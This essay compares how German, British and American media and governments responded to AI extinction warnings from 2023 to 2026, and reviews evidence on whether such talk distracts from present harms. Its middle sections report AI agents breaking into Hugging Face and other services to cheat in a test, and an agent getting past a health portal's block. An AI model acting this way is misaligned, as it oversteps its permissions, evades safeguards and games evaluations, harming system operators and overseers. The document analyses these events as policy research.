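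When the same researchers read the 600 articles on social justice closely, they did find that language about lost control, machine takeover and extinction spread after the pause letter, and that the relationship between people and machines shaped a fair part of the debate. They cite examples from the FAZ, *Die Zeit*, *Die Welt* and the *taz*, among others. They classed such language as dramatising metaphor, which is itself a framing, since people who expect machines to escape control mean it literally. They gave no figure for how many articles used it. But the articles were selected because they discussed social justice, so they quite often covered extinction and present harms together.

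*Die Zeit* wrote about extinction the day before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and the FAZ did so more than three weeks before. German editors clearly did not ignore the subject in 2023. These counts do not measure how often it came up or whether journalists took it seriously.

The breadth of the word "AI" also makes coverage hard to measure. *AI in the German Media*, in which researchers in Munich and Aarhus analysed four years of newspaper coverage, criticises studies of hype for treating AI as a fixed thing. It traces how newspapers construct AI, distinguishing stories about "AI in particular" from those about "AI in general". Every count in this field depends on the general meaning, because researchers find articles by searching for the word. The counts therefore combine articles about a program that detects tumours with articles about a hypothetical superintelligence,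 and a rise in articles about one looks like more attention to the other.

Comparisons with other countries are weaker still. Kieslich and colleagues cite an American and a Chinese study that also found coverage mostly optimistic, and British and Dutch studies that found the business perspective becoming more prominent. The German emphasis on business is therefore not unusual. However, the studies used different search terms and categories, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *Negotiating the Future of AI*, a dissertation on Germany, the United States and China, compares the three countries, but it is about how companies, governments, academics, media and campaigners negotiate visions of the future. To learn whether German papers wrote less about extinction than British or American ones, researchers would have to give coders in all three countries the same instructions, including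 a category for existential risk.

They would also need newer articles, because the detailed study by Grittmann and colleagues stops in November 2023. The Mercator foundation's funding for MeMo:KI, the project that recorded the sixfold rise in coverage, ended in August 2024. *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence 3.0*, which describes the project's successor at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, mentions only surveys, with a focus on work. The project therefore has no published plan to measure how German newspapers reported the attack on Hugging Face or the new warnings of September 2026.

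## How extinction warnings were received in Germany, Britain and the United States

On 29 March 2023, a German and an American news report covered the same pause letter but gave its most extreme risks different prominence. The German report, *Gruppe um Elon Musk*, called the letter a "dramatic warning" and opened with its most alarming question, whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), from WGBH in Boston, listed disinformation and lost jobs first and "more catastrophic future risks out of the realms of science fiction" last.

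These two articles are the opposite of what Germany's reputation would suggest, but they are weak evidence about two countries. The detailed counts of German coverage stop in 2023 and don't include Britain or the United States, so any comparison has to rely on individual reports, signatures and government actions. This evidence shows which reactions occurred, but not how common they were.

### Germans who signed, and what they meant by it

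The Future of Life Institute publishes the total number of signatures on the pause letter but no figures by country. In April, the BvD, a German association of data protection officers, announced in *6-monatige Pause für KI-Entwicklung* (2023) that its chairman, Thomas Spaeing, had signed. Spaeing complained that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race without the necessary planning and supervision. Most of this paraphrases the letter, but he added two examples of what was missing, testability and risk management, which are part of a data protection officer's daily work.

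In the same month, Rolf Schwartmann, chairman of another German data protection association, co-wrote the open letter that asked OpenAI for explanations instead of a halt. Brink and colleagues wrote in the letter that people in business, public administration and research, as well as the authorities, had come to see careless use of ChatGPT as a problem. Data protection experts, including the heads of their associations, had no common response to the pause letter.

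In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI now*, Holger Hoos, the Aachen professor who had signed, proposed a "CERN for AI", a public research centre open to the whole world and modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. LAION, a German open-source group, responded to the pause letter with a petition for a similar publicly funded centre, so that open models could keep up with the companies' models.

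A signature on the letter is weak evidence of what the signatory feared. The news site ForkLog reported that Emad Mostaque, then head of the British company Stability AI, signed it and wrote within hours that a six-month pause was not the best idea. He had wanted to support transparency, coordination and better governance. Science Surf's *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023), a blog on a German website, mentions that its writer also signed and adds that other people may have had other reasons. Even a complete list of German signatories would therefore not show how many Germans in research and business took extinction seriously that spring.

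### The same objections in Munich and California

Urs Gasser, who teaches technology policy at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), gave what could be seen as the typical German answer. He told TUM (2023) that a pause in technological development would not help and that talk of general AI distracted from more immediate questions. The EU was already working on a law that would ban comprehensive social scoring, while the US Congress was stuck. Gasser suggested that the prominent people who had signed the call for a pause should put pressure on American legislators instead.

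But Gasser came to Munich from Harvard, where he ran a well-known centre for research on the internet and society, so his answer hardly reflects a closed German expert culture. In *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* (2023), Axel Spies, who practises law in Washington and co-publishes a German data protection journal, also asked whether a moratorium was a solution. Experts like these read the same texts as their American colleagues and often respond in English.

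American critics had raised similar objections on the first day. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the first paper in the letter's list of references, replied that the real harms included wasted energy, according to ForkLog. A researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who had worked on interpreting language models for five or six years, told Murray he had not signed because the letter did not focus enough on concrete dangers and practical plans. He worried that companies might use models on a large scale and for critical tasks because they seem cleverer and more reliable than they are, and find this out too late.

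The German data protection inquiries had an American counterpart. That spring the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and suspend its large language models. The group's director, Marc Rotenberg, had also signed the pause letter. He saw no contradiction between halting new systems and complaining about an existing one, and presumably Spaeing didn't either. The main difference was that the German authorities started asking questions themselves, whereas in America a private group had to petition the regulator.

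### What governments did in 2023

Governments differed more than critics did, most visibly on 24 May 2023. In Berlin, the Bundestag's digital committee heard the ten experts whose opening statements did not mention extinction. In London, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement issued afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

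Before the hearing, the Bundestag committee sent its ten experts a list of questions, which Hacker, one of the ten, reproduces in a written statement. Question ten asked what they thought of the pause letter, which the committee described as signed by many recognised AI experts. But according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), the hearing was about "generative artificial intelligence", meaning systems that produce text and images and were already on the market, so a question about future systems was bound to be one item among many.

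The digital minister, Volker Wissing, had also called for European legislation in April, reacting more to ChatGPT than to the pause letter. He described AI's progress as breathtaking and expected it to change people's lives for the better, but he wanted the EU to act quickly, before it was too late, and to allow the technology only where it respected European values.

A group of members of the European Parliament (2023) answered the pause letter, sharing some of its concerns but disagreeing with its more alarmist statements. The AI Act was originally designed to cover particular high-risk uses, and they wanted to add rules for powerful general-purpose systems. The EU later adopted such rules. Negotiators had been discussing general-purpose AI before the letter appeared, so the letter's signatories deserve only part of the credit, but they probably influenced European law more than any laboratory's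 training schedule.

The British government, by contrast, wanted to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", according to the AI plans it published on the day the pause letter made the news (DW, *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development*, 2023). Having decided against a new law, Sunak's government needed another way to respond as the warnings grew. It gave a task force £100 million for work on the most capable models, and in June it announced an international summit, which it held at Bletchley Park in November. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but he told people not to lose sleep over it yet.

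Germany was among the 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration. Later in November, at the federal government's own digital summit in Jena, Wissing worried instead about overregulation. He said that Europe should not appear to want to be "the most strictly regulated market", because developers would then go elsewhere, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing warns Europe against too much AI regulation*. He and Sunak both wanted to avoid strict rules, but only Sunak had paired this with a programme for studying the most severe risks.

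The British turn had critics at home. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the trade union federation TUC, complained in an open letter that the Bletchley summit left out the workers and communities whom AI was already affecting, a concern German trade unionists shared.

American politicians' reaction to the warnings was less clear. In early May the White House told the companies' chief executives that they had a "moral" obligation to keep their products safe, according to a press report quoted on Science Surf. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs,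 and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still had not named his worst fear.

In May, an American politician who had a quotation about extinction in front of him asked about jobs, which is supposed to be the typical German response. Senators did hear the argument about loss of control at length in July, when Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei testified before the same subcommittee.

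### The call for a ban in October 2025

When the Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence, governments had largely shifted to other priorities. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February. The German government asked for more time to apply the AI Act's high-risk rules four weeks after the call. None of the three governments adopted the proposed ban.

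The appeal still attracted over four times as many signatures as the pause letter, with 134,015 on the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters. A lower figure of 71,390 elsewhere on the institute's website is presumably older. The institute again gives no breakdown by country. A month before the appeal, the American writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis, so English-speaking readers already had a book-length argument for a ban.

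In Germany, the campaign group PauseAI Germany took up the demand in a treaty proposal that it registered with the Bundestag the following January. This gave the idea only a modest place in German politics, because any organisation that lobbies the Bundestag can upload a position paper.

### A break-in that editors filed under IT security

In the summer of 2026, German editors had an actual event to report for the first time, and they initially treated it as a security problem. In the trade press, Elektroniknet's *Stellungnahmen zum Vorfall um OpenAI und Hugging Face* collected expert comments on how two OpenAI models had gained internet access on their own and broken into the Hugging Face platform. The experts came from cybersecurity companies, which sell protection against such break-ins.

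At the end of July, Rhein-Zeitung's *Hackerangriff von OpenAI umfangreicher als bislang bekannt* (2026) told readers in the Koblenz region that an OpenAI agent had also compromised four other online services. The newspaper labelled the story a "cyber incident", and the photo caption explained that the models had tried hacking to cheat in an internal test. The article described the break-in accurately but gave readers little reason to connect it with the question of whether people can keep control of AI.

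Spektrum's *Über 1000 Experten fordern KI-Bremsmechanismus*, an article in a popular science magazine, quickly linked the attack to a demand by more than 1,000 experts for a mechanism that could slow AI down. By November the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) was treating the subject as a matter of national security. PRIF Blog's *Wenn KI sich verselbständigt* (2026) argues that developers train such agents to be independent and good at solving problems, and that the agents had therefore found ways of acting that nobody had intended or wanted. It adds that the consequences could be far greater if companies or armed forces built comparable systems into power supplies, business processes or military decisions. The institute even thinks that automated attack and defence systems could conceivably escalate a conflict between themselves.

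Peace researchers in Frankfurt reached their loss-of-control scenario by studying war, without relying on a theory of superintelligence. The scenario is much closer to the concerns of the international safety community than to a dispute over data protection, although the researchers do not predict extinction.

### Who spoke in September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the United States, he soon appeared on CNN's evening programme *Anderson Cooper 360*, as Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* describes shock waves through the AI industry and far beyond it. The headlines were not particularly respectful. One called the warning a "rant" and the other called Coxon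 a "doomsayer".

The Cologne tabloid *Express* covered the story on 13 September with a report from the news agency dpa. Its headline, *KI-Forscher über „Gefahr, dass KI die Menschheit töte“*, quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the risk of AI killing humanity within the coming decade at more than ten percent. The article itself doesn't mention Hubinger or Coxon until far down the page. Most of it is about Amodei's plan to gain one or two years by slowing development, the agreement of Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and the postponement of OpenAI's stock market listing. Amodei's most specific fear in the article is that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

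The article quotes nobody from Germany. All the speakers ran an American AI company, worked for one or had just left one.

German experts joined in the next day. Amodei had published his proposal on a Saturday, and by Monday the Science Media Center had comments from nine researchers. Its introduction explained the three steps that Amodei had in mind:

- Outside teams would get largely unrestricted access to the development, testing and monitoring of the leading American models.
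- Democratic states would agree on common rules, voluntary at first, and might require a certificate for a model capable of breaking out of a test environment.
- Governments would coordinate the pace of development worldwide and could stop it if risks emerged. Developers might also hold back on AI that improves itself.

The Science Media Center also gave journalists a reason for suspicion. It noted that AI companies have an interest in publicity for their models and in protecting themselves from the consequences of incidents by warning in advance. German newspapers had voiced the same suspicion in 2019, when they dismissed talk of ethical AI as a marketing story. The centre, however, added that many of the risks seemed real or at least imaginable.

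Its experts also came from a wider range of fields than the subject might suggest. Hagendorff and colleagues included two law professors, Silja Vöneky and Matthias Kettemann, and the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson. A virologist was a sensible choice because virologists had spent years arguing over whether to halt experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The pause letter had cited this research as a precedent for stopping.

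On the same Monday morning, Thilo Hagendorff gave an interview to the public radio station Deutschlandfunk in which he supported a slowdown. The station published it online under the alarming headline *Ohne internationale Regulierung wird es superintelligente Maschinen geben, glaubt ein KI-Forscher* (2026), or "Without international regulation there will be superintelligent machines, an AI researcher believes". Below the headline was a Terminator skull with glowing red eyes, which suggests the kind of sudden takeover that Hagendorff considers unlikely.

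Later that month regional papers and news sites published explainers, and several put their doubts in the headline. Schwarzwälder Bote's *Weltuntergang durch KI* asked whether talk of the end of the world was just scaremongering, and whether such scenarios distract from the real dangers. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wenn KI-Agenten losschwärmen*, which ran in several regional papers, asked whether a loss of control was imminent. In *KI außer Kontrolle*, written for the broadcaster n-tv, Stoppel (2026) described a group of experts' catalogue of AI risks, from deepfakes and cyberattacks to a "hypothetical" superintelligence, and found that it often remained unclear how great the danger was. These editors considered extinction important enough to ask about, but did not treat it as an established threat.

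A second dpa report, from 24 September, covers almost the whole German debate. *Experten fordern Kurswechsel von KI-Konzernen*, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, reports that the heads of American AI companies addressed the UN Security Council for the first time. Amodei told the council that mistakes with AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Altman warned of loss of control and of too much power in too few hands. The article also reports that an OpenAI agent, which was only supposed to look for health statistics, got around the barriers of an Australian government health insurance portal after the website blocked its request for the data.

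This time dpa asked for German opinions. Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, who heads the Hasso Plattner Institute for IT research in Potsdam, said that if the companies meant their warnings seriously, they should open their "black box" to an independent team that included leading European researchers without commercial interests. She also wanted a more sober debate, did not expect an uncontrollable super-AI in the foreseeable future and insisted that a human must make the final decision. The federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said that manufacturers had a duty to set tight limits for AI agents, with clear roles, restricted rights and mandatory checks.

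The article then turns to data protection, citing a survey of more than 4,000 users by Proton, an IT company that sells privacy-friendly services. In Germany, 68 percent had discussed sensitive subjects such as mental health, finances or sexuality with a chatbot. About 40 percent had little or no trust in the providers' data protection, 51 percent feared that companies would use private conversations for advertising profiles, and 43 percent worried that their entries would help train new models. The last part of the article is about AI skills at work.

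A reader in East Friesland could therefore read about a risk to all of humanity and then about career advice in about four minutes. The journalists evidently saw no need to choose between the two subjects.

Researchers who study markets and law also asked who would benefit from the warnings rather than whether they were true. In *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, the Weizenbaum-Institut asks Sebastian Koth, who studies how digital markets emerge, why companies would demand rules that could restrict them. In *Wie kann die KI-Entwicklung sicherer werden*, Kettemann wants AI development to become fairer as well as safer and thinks the companies themselves could provide much of the solution. Both are fair subjects for research, but by that autumn the companies and their critics agreed that agents had broken into other people's computers, so an analysis of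 motives could no longer settle whether the warnings were true.

### A minister with two messages

The federal government reacted to the incidents before Coxon's resignation made headlines. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the risks real and demanded international oversight of AI modelled on nuclear supervision, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026), an early September news report. PauseAI Germany had asked for such an authority in January. Wildberger did not endorse the campaign's ban on superintelligence, but a conservative minister had adopted the comparison with nuclear technology that the Federation of German Scientists had made in 2018 with little effect.

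At the end of the month, *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026) reported that Wildberger had again warned of AI that acts on its own and had demanded more safety from AI companies. In the same few days, he warned that Germany was becoming more dependent on American AI companies.

In November the emphasis changed. Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026) reported that Wildberger wanted both speed and trust in making Germany an "AI country". At the government's digital summit he divided the public into his own "Team Yes" and a "Team No". Menhard's *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (2026), a report for the Catholic news agency KNA, complains that he put everyone who pointed to risks in Team No and called them worriers.

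Menhard's report on a digital policy summit in Germany criticises the minister. She says the organisers either did not invite civil society groups or moved them to side events. People who wanted to talk about privacy felt out of place. Kai Dittmann of the Society for Civil Rights, a group that brings strategic lawsuits, felt there was no serious discussion of whether people can reach public offices online and whether those offices protect their privacy. Jutta Horstmann, who spoke for an association of open-source companies, felt the summit lacked a positive vision of how AI could serve society.

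In his next interview, reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (1 December 2026), Wildberger said he expects AI to give the economy a strong boost. He also expects it to make it harder for young people to start a career, which he called a task for a whole generation.

The minister's two messages are partly compatible, since he can want an international authority for the most dangerous systems and still want every town hall to use a chatbot. They are harder to reconcile in public, because he told companies in September that the risks were real and told Germans in November that people who pointed to risks were on the wrong team. The American government had a similar problem. According to the *Express* report, the White House, too, cited the race with China as a reason to move fast, but the companies in that race were now asking to slow down.

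Outside the government, Social Democrats supplied some of the arguments for control. In the essay for the Erhard Eppler Circle, Fersen noted that researchers had no tested safety architecture for a system that clearly surpasses people at almost everything. The objection applies to Wildberger's "Team Yes" as much as to the military plans the essay criticises, because it concerns whether a country that says yes knows what it is agreeing to.

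### A difference mainly of timing

The German government differed from the British mostly in timing. Sunak combined talk of lost control with promises of growth in 2023, and Wildberger did the same in 2026. Britain founded its institute for testing the most capable models in November 2023, while Germany's National Security Council decided on one in June 2026. The British institute has therefore had two and a half more years to hire people who understand the models, though a German official could defend the delay by saying that Germany waited for evidence while Britain acted on forecasts.

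German and American experts differed only in degree in their response to the warnings. Both countries had experts who signed the pause letter and experts who criticized it. In 2026, the head of the Hasso Plattner Institute saw no uncontrollable super-AI coming, but many American researchers had said the same in 2023. The warnings had fewer and less famous supporters among German experts, and these supporters were rarely the first to speak.

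Germany's lack of a frontier laboratory of the American kind best explains this last point. Coxon could resign from Anthropic, and Sunak could talk to the founders of Google DeepMind in London. Nobody in Germany could make news by leaving such a company or by testifying about what it was building. Wildberger described the same weakness in economic terms in *Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI* (2026). But the lack of a laboratory does not determine what people think. Canada has no company on OpenAI's scale either, and Hinton and Bengio, the two most prominent scientists behind the warnings, built their careers there.

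Canada's example supports a second explanation, that expert culture matters more than industry. Prominent scientists can make a subject respectable among colleagues who would otherwise avoid it. German AI research had no comparable advocate in 2023, and the country's best-known commentators on AI were philosophers and lawyers, who asked about meaning and liability. This explanation has since weakened. In September 2026, journalists looking for a German expert on loss of control found several, some of whom had worked on AI safety for years.

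The AI Act probably explains most of what German politicians did in 2023. They had a draft law, so they could treat every warning as an argument for or against one of its clauses. Sunak had no such law and offered a summit and an institute instead. But the draft does not explain why Germany tried to keep the largest models out of the act's binding rules, or why Wildberger asked for a global authority in 2026, when the rules for general-purpose models had been in force for a year. He could have pointed to the AI Act if he had thought it dealt with agents that break out of a test.

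## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings believe the warnings do harm by drawing attention away from discrimination, surveillance and job losses. The board of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, raised this concern in *Our view on the global conversation about the societal risks of AI*, published on 12 June 2023, less than two weeks after the one-sentence extinction statement. The board granted that nobody could rule out apocalyptic visions of AI, but feared that focusing on an uncontrollable machine "may divert attention" from privacy violations, lost jobs and the power of AI companies.

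In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp explain how talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms. Some people who worry about extinction multiply its probability by the number of people who might ever live. Even a one percent chance then outweighs any harm to people alive today, so a case of discrimination can never take priority. This is a good objection to their reasoning, but many who warn about AI don't set priorities that way. Thilo Hagendorff, for example, wants AI development to slow down and rejects numerical estimates of extinction risk.

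### What would have to be true

The claim is that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms than they otherwise would. This is hard to test because it depends on how much they would have cared without hearing about extinction. Concern about surveillance could rise after an extinction warning and the claim could still be true, because concern might have risen more without the warning.

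Talk of extinction may distract newspapers or lawmakers from present harms even if it does not distract citizens. A nurse who reads about extinction might object to biased hiring software as much as before, while her newspaper drops an article about the software and parliament postpones a debate on it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds most of the argument unsupported. Critics who say that extinction talk increases hype and investment, for example, would have to show that it caused the increase and that the increase keeps people from dealing with present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made people worry about extinction. German newspaper coverage fits this order, since it had almost quintupled before the pause letter appeared.

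### Three experiments from Zurich

The best evidence on citizens comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, along with their opening sentences. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would react to the content rather than to differences in writing.

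Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, people who had read about extinction should have given those harms lower ratings than the control group did.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
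|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
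| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually take a result seriously if P is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would pass by luck alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

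People who read headlines about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it. They did not think AI was less capable of causing present harms, and in February they thought it was more capable. In June, every group thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. The groups rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

Only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the diversion claim, and it narrowly missed the threshold. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated all the statements instead of one per category. The June P value implies that the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small diversion is therefore still possible, but one as large as in May is unlikely.

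The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results justify. The text is more cautious, reporting no "consistent evidence" that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes also says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

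Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines, not of the whole debate, because by February 2024 the control group had already lived through nearly a year of extinction warnings. Participants' ratings of harm also don't measure their attention, since someone could rate biased software as harmful as before and still spend more time reading about superintelligence.

Some psychologists believe that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear leaves less room for old ones. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) tested whether this happened to concern about climate change by surveying the same 1,858 people in Britain before and during the pandemic, in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern had fallen. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a later review, calls the evidence mixed and cites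 other studies that found declines in climate worry, online discussion of climate change and attention to media coverage of it.

### Would Germans react in the same way?

The Zurich result does not depend on any American institution, so it is a reasonable first guess for Germany. However, the puzzling drop occurred in the only experiment with British participants, and Hoes and Gilardi repeated that experiment only with Americans. Britons may have reacted differently to the headlines, so Germans might too. Germans also trust their news more than people in most countries do, so alarming headlines could influence them more.

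The closest German experiment looked at coverage of AI's benefits and its risks to jobs and privacy, not extinction. Between December 2020 and January 2021, Fücker (2022) gave 449 people one of four versions of an invented news article. The results appear in *Medien zwischen Angstmachern und Hoffnungsstiftern*, a chapter in a volume from Heidelberg. The basic version reported on a business conference, defined AI and gave some facts about German research. The second added AI's promise for the economy and medicine, the third added the danger of lost jobs and privacy, and the fourth included both additions.

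Average worry was 2.27 among readers of the basic article and 3.11 among those who read about the dangers. Readers of the combined article averaged 2.99, so also reading about the benefits did little to reduce their worry. Ratings of AI's opportunities were nearly identical in all four groups.

Ratings of AI's risks changed less clearly. They averaged 10.04 for the basic article, 10.87 for the article on dangers and 11.39 for the combined one, and only readers of the combined article gave significantly higher ratings than readers of the basic one. The difference between the combined article and the one on dangers alone could easily be chance, so the results don't show that balanced reporting frightens people more. Fucker's further analysis suggests that the article on dangers raised risk ratings by making people worry. But she measured both worry and risk ratings after people had read the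 article, so it is hard to tell which came first.

German readers could take in one message about AI without discarding another, which is the most useful result for judging whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It is only a parallel, because hope and fear may not compete in the way two fears do. The sample was also unusual, since Fücker recruited most participants through social media and two thirds had a university degree.

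KIRA's poll of April 2023 provides a rough check with a broader sample. More than half of respondents chose each of the top three dangers, which were a super-AI, influence on public discourse, and surveillance. The shares that bidt reports add up to 169 percent, so at least 34 percent of respondents must have chosen two or more of the three. At least 12 percent chose both the super-AI and surveillance. Fear of extinction did not prevent large numbers of people from fearing present harms a few weeks after the pause letter.

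The poll can't show what caused these answers. Without the letter, the share choosing surveillance might have been 65 percent rather than 54, and nobody put the same questions to a group that had not heard of the letter. Respondents could also choose several dangers, so choosing one didn't mean giving up another. Some people worry a lot and choose most of the options.

In Bitkom's spring surveys, worry about personal data fell as worry about AI's power grew, which fits the diversion claim somewhat better. But other worries fell too, so people might just have been getting used to AI.

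The best support for the claim comes from an older German study. Brosius and Kepplinger (1995), in *Killer and Victim Issues*, compared all the news programmes of the two major television stations in 1986 with 53 weekly surveys on 16 issues. They found no "killer issues", which displace several others at once, in the coverage, but they did find some in public concern. When television reported more on these issues, people became more concerned about them and less concerned about others. The study measured concern during a year of real news, which the Zurich experiments could not do. However, it dealt with separate issues, whereas different dangers of one technology may reinforce each other.

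### Newspaper space

Extinction warnings do not seem to dominate news coverage of AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of them, compared with 13.6 percent for privacy problems, 13 percent for discrimination and about a quarter for economic risks, including job losses. In European outlets the existential share was somewhat higher, at 9 percent.

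These figures cast doubt on the ELLIS board's belief that extinction dominated public discussion. They are approximate because a language model did most of the sorting, and the researchers kept only six categories that it recognised well enough. The articles were also all in English, so the European figure is weak evidence of what Germans read.

Even a small number of extinction stories could have replaced articles on something else, so change over time is more informative than their share of coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) finds that Swedish opinion articles put more emphasis on short-term risks after ChatGPT's release. But long-term risks were not very prominent in those articles, so they offer little evidence of what happens when extinction becomes a major story.

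To test this for Germany, researchers would have to code newspaper articles week by week, with separate categories for existential risk and for each present harm. They could then check whether coverage of discrimination or surveillance fell after the extinction statement of May 2023 or the warnings of September 2026. They would need to measure both the number of articles on present harms and their share of AI coverage. If a newspaper went from 20 AI articles a week to 30, and from five on present harms to six, the share would fall from 25 to 20 percent even though the number rose. AI coverage grew roughly sixfold in early 2023, so newspapers could add articles on extinction without cutting those on present harms.

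### Lawmakers' time

Parliaments have less room to expand debate because committee hours are limited. Still, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches in 33 parliaments, finds that AI took up 1.06 percent of debate in 2023 and 1.70 percent in 2026. Over the same period, the part of the AI debate that dealt with work grew from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. The share of all debate about AI and work therefore roughly tripled, from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent, while extinction warnings became common. Not all of these speeches were about harm, since the category includes skills and productivity, and work might have received even more time without the warnings.

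Critics who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms have a stronger case in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the third draft moved discrimination from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list. Developers still had to assess loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

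The change may have had another cause. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, attributes it to a narrow reading of the AI Act, in which a risk counts only if it results from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under this reading, discrimination doesn't count because simple software can discriminate too. CDT objects that the act itself includes discrimination among its examples. But drafters could have reached this reading through legal reasoning, without giving extinction much thought.

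The AI Act's high-risk rules also guard against discrimination, but the 2025 campaign to postpone them was mainly about economic growth. In that case, economic concerns rather than fears of extinction took priority over present harms.

Loi and colleagues point to influence behind the scenes. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, funded a fellowship that placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that people worried about extinction gained access to lawmakers, but not that anyone else lost it. Loi and colleagues also report that the foundation gave 336 million dollars to AI safety research, but this money was diverted from work on present harms only if it would otherwise have gone there.

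Some lawmakers also claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic concerns distract them from nearer problems, though the House did not rule out catastrophe. Since it gave this warning, the House itself was probably not very distracted.

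*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether it affects funding and regulation. Researchers could help answer that question by randomly assigning different briefings to members of parliament or their staff, then asking them to divide ten committee hours between AI topics. Participants could give one topic more time only by giving others less, a choice the Zurich ratings did not require. To explain a particular decision, such as the change to the code, researchers would have to compare the drafts and interview the people who wrote them.

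### Does concern about present harms crowd out preparation for catastrophe?

People who fear loss of control can argue that talk of present harms draws attention away from extinction risk. In 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* argues against setting existential risk aside. If enough people follow *Nature*'s advice, the argument goes, nobody will prepare for a disaster that allows no second chance.

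This is also a claim about cause and effect, and it has not been confirmed among citizens either. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate harms and rated existential ones as well, but they report no effect size for this comparison. Others could calculate it from their published data.

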